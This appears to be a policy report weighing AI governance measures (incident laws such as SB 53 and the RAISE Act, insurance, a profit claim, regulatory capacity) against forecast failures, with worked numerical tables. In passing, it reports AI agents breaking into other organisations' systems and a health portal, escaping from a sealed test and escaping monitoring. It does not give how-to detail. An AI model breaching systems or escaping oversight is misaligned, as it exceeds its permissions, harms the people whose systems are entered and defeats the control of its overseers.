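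Society gains from an incident if the incident raises the expected value of a good law by more than the damage it does. As an invented example, suppose a law is worth 50 and has a 5% chance of passing in a normal year, so its expected value is 2.5. An incident does damage of 5 and raises the chance to 40%. The law's expected value rises to 20, or 15 after subtracting the damage, so society is 12.5 better off than without the incident. If the damage were 30, society would be 12.5 worse off. Drafting the law takes little by comparison, only a few lawyers and experts, some political effort, and updates as the technology changes.

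The calculation assumes the law is good. If half of the laws passed in a hurry did harm worth 30, the average law would be worth only 10, and even the small incident would leave society 3.5 worse off. Careful drafting beforehand therefore matters as much for the quality of the law as for how quickly it can be passed.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California passed an AI safety law without a disaster prompting it, but an earlier bill had failed. SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused on the most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

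Newsom asked a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to study the question. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. The new law dropped compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement, but it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

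New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The largest fine fell from $30 million to $3 million, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Most of the law applies from January 2027.

The two states show that a prepared proposal can survive defeat, although this one became weaker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the weaker version in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risk. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the evidence they produced to guide stricter laws later.

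SB 53's wording supports his worry. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The drafters had imagined more dramatic accidents than those of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into other organisations' systems but injured nobody. A developer could plausibly argue that the law does not require it to report such a break-in.

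Amodei says the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which found serious weaknesses in software, have now made the risks clear enough for binding rules. He wants compulsory outside testing for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic published a draft proposal with the essay. Policy windows are supposed to work this way, but they favour those who can afford to prepare, and AI companies can afford it better than most. Amodei has used the same logic to urge wealthy people to support a good tax on AI, warning that the alternative is "a bad version designed by a mob", as Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports.

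### What followed the 2026 incidents

Australia's response to the June breach of a Medicare portal is the clearest case of a government acting after an AI incident. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach in September, The Straits Times reported that AI laws planned from 2027 might require companies to report such breaches (*Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026).

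On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It plans compulsory reporting and a new regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026; So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026), as well as "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The review had recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines. Five months after the Medicare breach, Australia had not yet passed a new law.

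The damage was small, so Australia could gain overall if the law turns out well. But it is a weak test of prepared legislation, because hardly any of the work was ready beforehand. In the United States, the federal response to more dangerous models came mostly from the White House, which slowed the release of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for safety and security reviews. The White House acted quickly, but a president can also easily drop such measures.

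Having proposals ready before a crisis does not guarantee a good law. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of it came from proposals that officials had wanted for years. The government later used one section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until a court ruled in 2015 that the law did not allow it and Congress ended the programme.

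Even a bill that is ready can fail after a shock. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a bill to extend background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate, although most Americans supported it. The economists Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that a mass shooting leads to about 15% more gun bills in a state's legislature over the following year. But where Republicans controlled the legislature, the laws that passed tended to loosen gun rules, which suggests that a shock helps the side that already has the votes.

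Prepared AI legislation has therefore not been shown to gain from surprise. It is still worth drafting, because it costs little and a government that has to act quickly will probably do better with a careful draft than without one.

### Safety that improves with each failure

Jin and Lee, whose work on wrong models appeared at the start of the report, define antifragile AI safety by how a system learns over time. Developers update their picture of the world whenever a new attack or accident shows that it was wrong. The test averages the robustness gap, the regret from relying on a wrong model, over all the updates so far:

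average gap = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) / T

The system is antifragile if this average falls as the number of updates, T, increases, and fragile if it rises. For example, if the gaps are 50, 40 and 30, the average falls from 50 to 45 to 40.

A developer can meet this definition even when its latest gap has doubled. If the gaps were 50, 10 and 20, the average would still fall, from 50 to 30 to about 27. A developer that improved steadily without any accident would also meet it, so a falling average does not show that accidents helped. Measuring the gap directly requires knowing the best policy, so Jin and Lee suggest estimating it with detailed simulations and repeated stress tests.

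Jin and Lee's practical advice is more useful than the formula. They want developers to invite outside testers, keep changing benchmarks as attackers adapt, and share failures in a public database like the one that security researchers use for software flaws. This requires computing power and specialists that smaller laboratories may lack, and published flaws can help attackers before developers fix them. Jin and Lee say some existing methods already work partly this way. For instance, researchers have improved language models through rounds in which people write examples designed to fool them. But they consider it an open problem to design methods that reliably shrink the gap, because catastrophic failures are rare and adversaries may adapt faster than developers.

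An incident leaves society better off if:

d × s × T > D

Here D is the damage, d is the chance that developers detect the failure and learn the right lesson, s is the loss the lesson prevents each year, and T is now the number of years the lesson stays useful. Suppose an incident causes 8 in damage and its lesson would prevent 4 in losses a year for five years. Society gains 12 if developers are certain to learn the lesson and breaks even on average if the chance is 40%. If the lesson goes out of date after one year, society loses even if developers are certain to learn it.

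Air travel shows how well this can work. NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimated that airline passengers' risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, radar and training account for much of this fall, so reporting can't explain all of it. Aircraft also stay in service for decades, so each lesson can be useful for many years, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

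OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed by this standard. The monitoring it added after the July attacks did not prevent the September escape, which took a different route. Jin and Lee use the term "fragility trap" for a cycle of fixing each problem after it is discovered. After the second escape, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet, which is closer to what Jin and Lee recommend because it protects against a whole class of failures.

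### What incident reporting has changed

Legal reporting duties have had little time to work. California's began in January 2026, New York's start in 2027, and Australia has none yet. California will publish its first yearly summary of reports, without company names, in 2027. So far the most visible changes have followed disclosures by OpenAI itself, including the one that led to the Australian review.

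The Medicare breach also shows that several steps can fail between an accident and its lesson. The government did not know about the breach for three months, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays among officials in Canberra. The government then published the review's recommendations without its findings, so other agencies and AI developers cannot learn exactly what went wrong. In terms of the formula, d was low, which wasted part of the chance to learn from an incident that had done little harm.

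Punishment can lower d further. The Australian review asked for options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. OpenAI reported the breach itself, and a company that faced prosecution would have more reason to stay quiet. A law could avoid this by treating prompt reports leniently, as aviation does for honest mistakes, and punishing concealment much more heavily.

The case for a net gain from surprise is strongest for deliberate tests in simulations or sealed systems, because developers choose the size of the failure and are already watching for it. These tests can still go wrong, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from one. Learning from accidents in public use is so far a hedge, because it reduces the harm from the next failure but hasn't yet been shown to bring benefits that outweigh the harm from the last. Neither approach helps with a failure that society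 doesn't survive or that nobody detects.

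## A worked AI governance portfolio

Regulatory capacity, insurance, a public claim on AI profits and laws drafted in advance are each useful after a different kind of surprise, so a government could hold all four as a portfolio. Their combined value depends partly on how often forecasts about AI fail, and recent forecasts have been both too high and too low.

### Forecasts that broke

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

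Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had expected the best model to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, and forecasters in a separate survey had expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did.

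The group's forecasts then moved earlier again. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

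Twelve weeks later they abandoned the forecast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that the test scores of the company's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, under even the forecasters' most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think AI able to replace a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

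The new forecast may also prove wrong. The group's methods now give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, and METR's estimate depends on how it rates the difficulty of test questions. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, other assumptions put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the public version omits the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause. If the speed-up were only 1.1 times, AI's share of it would be tiny and the August forecast might have held.

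A second example comes from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects, half of which had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and had people judge the results (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8%. The best score reached 41.3% on 9 November 2026, in the results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

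A reasonable forecaster could have missed this. In the summer, a straight line through the first score and the 15.8% would have given about 24% by November, and a steady doubling would have given about 50%. The actual score was closer to 50%, but two points weren't enough to show which curve was right. Some of the earlier rise also came from giving the newer agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise their drafts.

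The index leaves out work that involves dealing with other people, so it doesn't show that AI can do 41% of remote jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, treats the jump as proof that the model can handle work no earlier one could. A labour ministry's plan based on the October 2025 score would have been badly out of date within 13 months.

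### Proposals to apply these methods to AI

The second article in Reddel's two-part series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes how AI governance researchers could use robust decision making. Reddel suggests simulating companies, regulators and users as agents that follow their own rules, then searching for policies that perform well across thousands of simulated futures. The article only sketches its examples, fairness and existential risk.

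Later proposals use other parts of the approach. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes rules for government bodies that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, with preset triggers and a review every three or six months. Xavier states that the framework is untested. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, started its 2025 AI scenarios from 25 candidate parameters, as a robust decision making study would, but it wrote narratives and did not score policies against them.

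Nobody appears to have published a full analysis for AI governance, with a set of policies, a model that links them to outcomes, and a search for the conditions in which each policy fails. The main obstacle is probably the lack of such a model. The Colorado River states disagreed about a lot, but they had a river model they could all use. The AI Futures Project has a model of AI progress that analysts could run under many assumptions. Lifland and colleagues did something similar after METR's estimate, discarding the simulated futures that did not match it. Their model covers how fast AI improves, but not what a regulator or an insurance contract would achieve.

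### Four measures, five outcomes

Until someone builds such a model, a small table can at least show which assumptions matter. The numbers below are invented and could be in billions of dollars. With no measures, society loses 40 if AI advances much faster than forecast, because institutions can't keep up, and 5 if AI stalls and investment goes to waste. A serious incident costs 60. Profits far above forecast cost 20, because wages fall while a few shareholders get rich. The middle rows show how much each measure changes the result, after subtracting the measure's cost.

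| | Forecast holds | AI much faster | AI stalls | Serious incident | Profits far above forecast | Average of the four breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0 | −40 | −5 | −60 | −20 | −31.25 |
| Change from regulatory capacity | −3 | +20 | −3 | +20 | −3 | +8.5 |
| Change from insurance | −2 | −2 | −2 | +15 | −2 | +2.25 |
| Change from profit claim | −1 | +15 | −1 | −1 | +35 | +12 |
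| Change from prepared law | −1 | +5 | −1 | +10 | −1 | +3.25 |
| **All four measures** | −7 | −2 | −12 | −16 | +9 | −5.25 |
| Insurance alone | −2 | −42 | −7 | −45 | −22 | −29 |

The four measures together narrowly pass the average test, since society averages −5.25 when the forecast breaks and gets −7 when it holds. On the break test, the portfolio leaves society better off than in the forecast case if AI advances much faster or profits are very high, and worse off if AI stalls or there is an incident. Insurance alone is a plain hedge, since society averages −29 when the forecast breaks and gets −2 when it holds.

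The portfolio is a much better choice than its narrow pass suggests. If the four breaks are equally likely, it beats doing nothing unless the forecast is more than 79% likely to hold.

Insurance is the weakest purchase of the four because it pays out in only one column. On its own, it is worth adding only if the forecast has less than a 53% chance of holding. Without it, the other three measures fail the average test, at −7.5 against −5, so the portfolio no longer gains from surprise. If the forecast had a 60% chance of holding, a government that wanted the best average result would still drop the insurance. But it would then lose 31 in an incident instead of 16, which is the main reason to keep the insurance.

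### What reverses the result

In the table, the government always uses its powers in time. Suppose it does so only half the time, perhaps because officials hesitate or the legislature is deadlocked, but still pays for the staff and the drafting. The average result in the faster case falls from −2 to −16.5, and in the incident case from −16 to −33. The average over the four breaks drops to about −13.1, well below −7, so the gain disappears.

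Write p for the share of cases in which the government acts in time:

average of the four breaks = −21 + 15.75 × p

This exceeds −7 only if p is above 89%. Few governments act that reliably, as the delays over Australia's Medicare breach and Hawke's Bay's coastal works showed. Even if p is 50%, the portfolio is still better than doing nothing unless the forecast is more than 72% likely to hold. A government that often acts late should therefore still want these measures, but it shouldn't expect to gain from surprise.

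The next table shows how far each of the other assumptions can move on its own before the gain disappears. When the share of one break changes, the other three stay equally likely.

| Assumption | In the example | The gain disappears if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breaks that are serious incidents | 25% | above 37% |
| Share of breaks in which AI stalls | 25% | above 44% |
| Share of breaks with very high profits | 25% | below 16% |
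| Damage if AI is much faster | 40 | above 47 |
| Damage from a serious incident | 60 | above 67 |
| Profit claim's payout if profits are very high, before cost | 36 | below 29 |

The portfolio's gain from surprise depends mainly on the profit claim. If very high profits were impossible, the other three breaks would average −10, worse than the forecast case. The payout also has to be a net gain for society. The claim brings in 52 before costs across the faster and high-profit cases. If more than about 13% of that came from the country's own shareholders, and the money was worth as much to them as to the recipients, the net gain would be too small and the portfolio would become a hedge. A country with no leading AI company is therefore better placed to gain from this portfolio than the United States, provided it can collect the payout.

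### Choosing the measures

A second insurance policy, which would also cost 2 and pay 17 in an incident, would leave society better off after an incident (−1) than without one (−9). That creates the same bad incentive as any hedge that pays more than the damage, even though the portfolio would pass the test by a wider margin than before, averaging −3 over the breaks against −9 if the forecast held. The second policy would also do nothing about a stall, the only break for which the portfolio has no payoff. A government could cover a stall by giving subsidies and training grants an expiry date, so that money set aside for a boom became available for something else.

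Capacity also has to exist before the break. If the agency is still hiring when AI speeds up, it costs 3 and achieves nothing in that column, and the average over the four breaks falls to −11. The AI Futures Project's record shows how hard it is to time the funding. An agency that needs two years to become useful and has to be ready by the end of 2027 should have started by the end of 2025. A few weeks after that date, the project reported that progress was running well behind its scenario, so a finance ministry would have had a defensible reason to wait in February 2026. The decision to fund the agency therefore has to rest on a judgment about lead times, not on the latest forecast.

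Someone also has to be responsible for acting when a trigger is met. Xavier wants governments to assign responsibilities explicitly among developers, the agencies that use AI, security staff, lawyers and auditors. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle who can order a halt. A named official with the legal power to order one, and a duty to explain publicly why a trigger did not lead to action, would raise p more than extra staff would.

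The trigger needs a reliable measurement. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the Remote Labor Index's human judges with an AI judge, the AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while the human judges gave it 6.3%. A law that triggered wage insurance at 15% would have taken effect based on the AI's score, even though the human judges' score was less than half the threshold. A false alarm that cost more than 7 in any one of the four breaks would erase the portfolio's gain.

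### When measures fail together

The −33 in the incident case is an average, so it doesn't show how likely the worst outcome is. If the agency and the legislature fail independently, each half the time, there is a 25% chance that both fail and society loses 50. If the same cause disables both, such as a president who dislikes the agency and would veto the bill, that chance rises to 50%, but the average is still −33.

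Insurance can fail in the same incident. If the incident brings down AI shares and the insurer with them, society loses 67, which is 7 more than if it had bought nothing. This is realistic because the agency, the insurer and the legislature may all rely on the developer's own report of what happened, so all three measures fail if the developer stays silent. A catastrophe bond would protect against the insurer's bankruptcy, and government testers with their own access to the models would reduce the dependence on the developer.

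The breaks can also happen together. Faster progress makes both high profits and serious incidents more likely, so treating them as separate columns is convenient but not very realistic. If AI speeds up and causes an incident in the same year, the damage is 100. An agency with one team and one prepared bill probably can't deal fully with both problems. If each measure helps only once, by the higher of its figures for the two cases, society ends up at −40.

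A government should therefore set a limit on the loss it can bear and compare it with the loss in each of these combinations before looking at the average. If the limit is 50, the loss stays just within it when both the agency and the law fail, but exceeds it when the insurance fails too. To stay within the limit in every case, the government would have to reduce the damage directly, for example by requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests, because the measures that take effect only after the damage can all fail.

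### False precision

The figure of −5.25 is calculated from guesses, so its two decimal places overstate its precision. Before costs, the measures' payoffs total 132 across the four breaks, and the damage totals 125. The whole gain comes from that difference of 7. It would disappear if every payoff were 6% smaller, and no economist can estimate the value of a prepared AI law that precisely.

If each damage and payoff could instead be up to a quarter higher or lower than stated, independently of the others, the portfolio would gain in roughly 70% of the combinations, assuming the government always acted in time. This shows the uncertainty better than a single average, but it isn't a 70% chance of gaining. The calculation counts every combination equally, as the Colorado analysis counted every simulated future, and there is no reason to think the combinations are equally likely.

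Some disagreements don't fit in the table. Lifland and colleagues responded to their revised forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Readers who agree would treat "AI much faster" as possible ruin, not as −40. Those who expect a stall may see the 7 as a yearly loss with no benefit. Both groups could still use the table to argue about one number at a time, and p is a good place to start because governments leave a record of how quickly they act.
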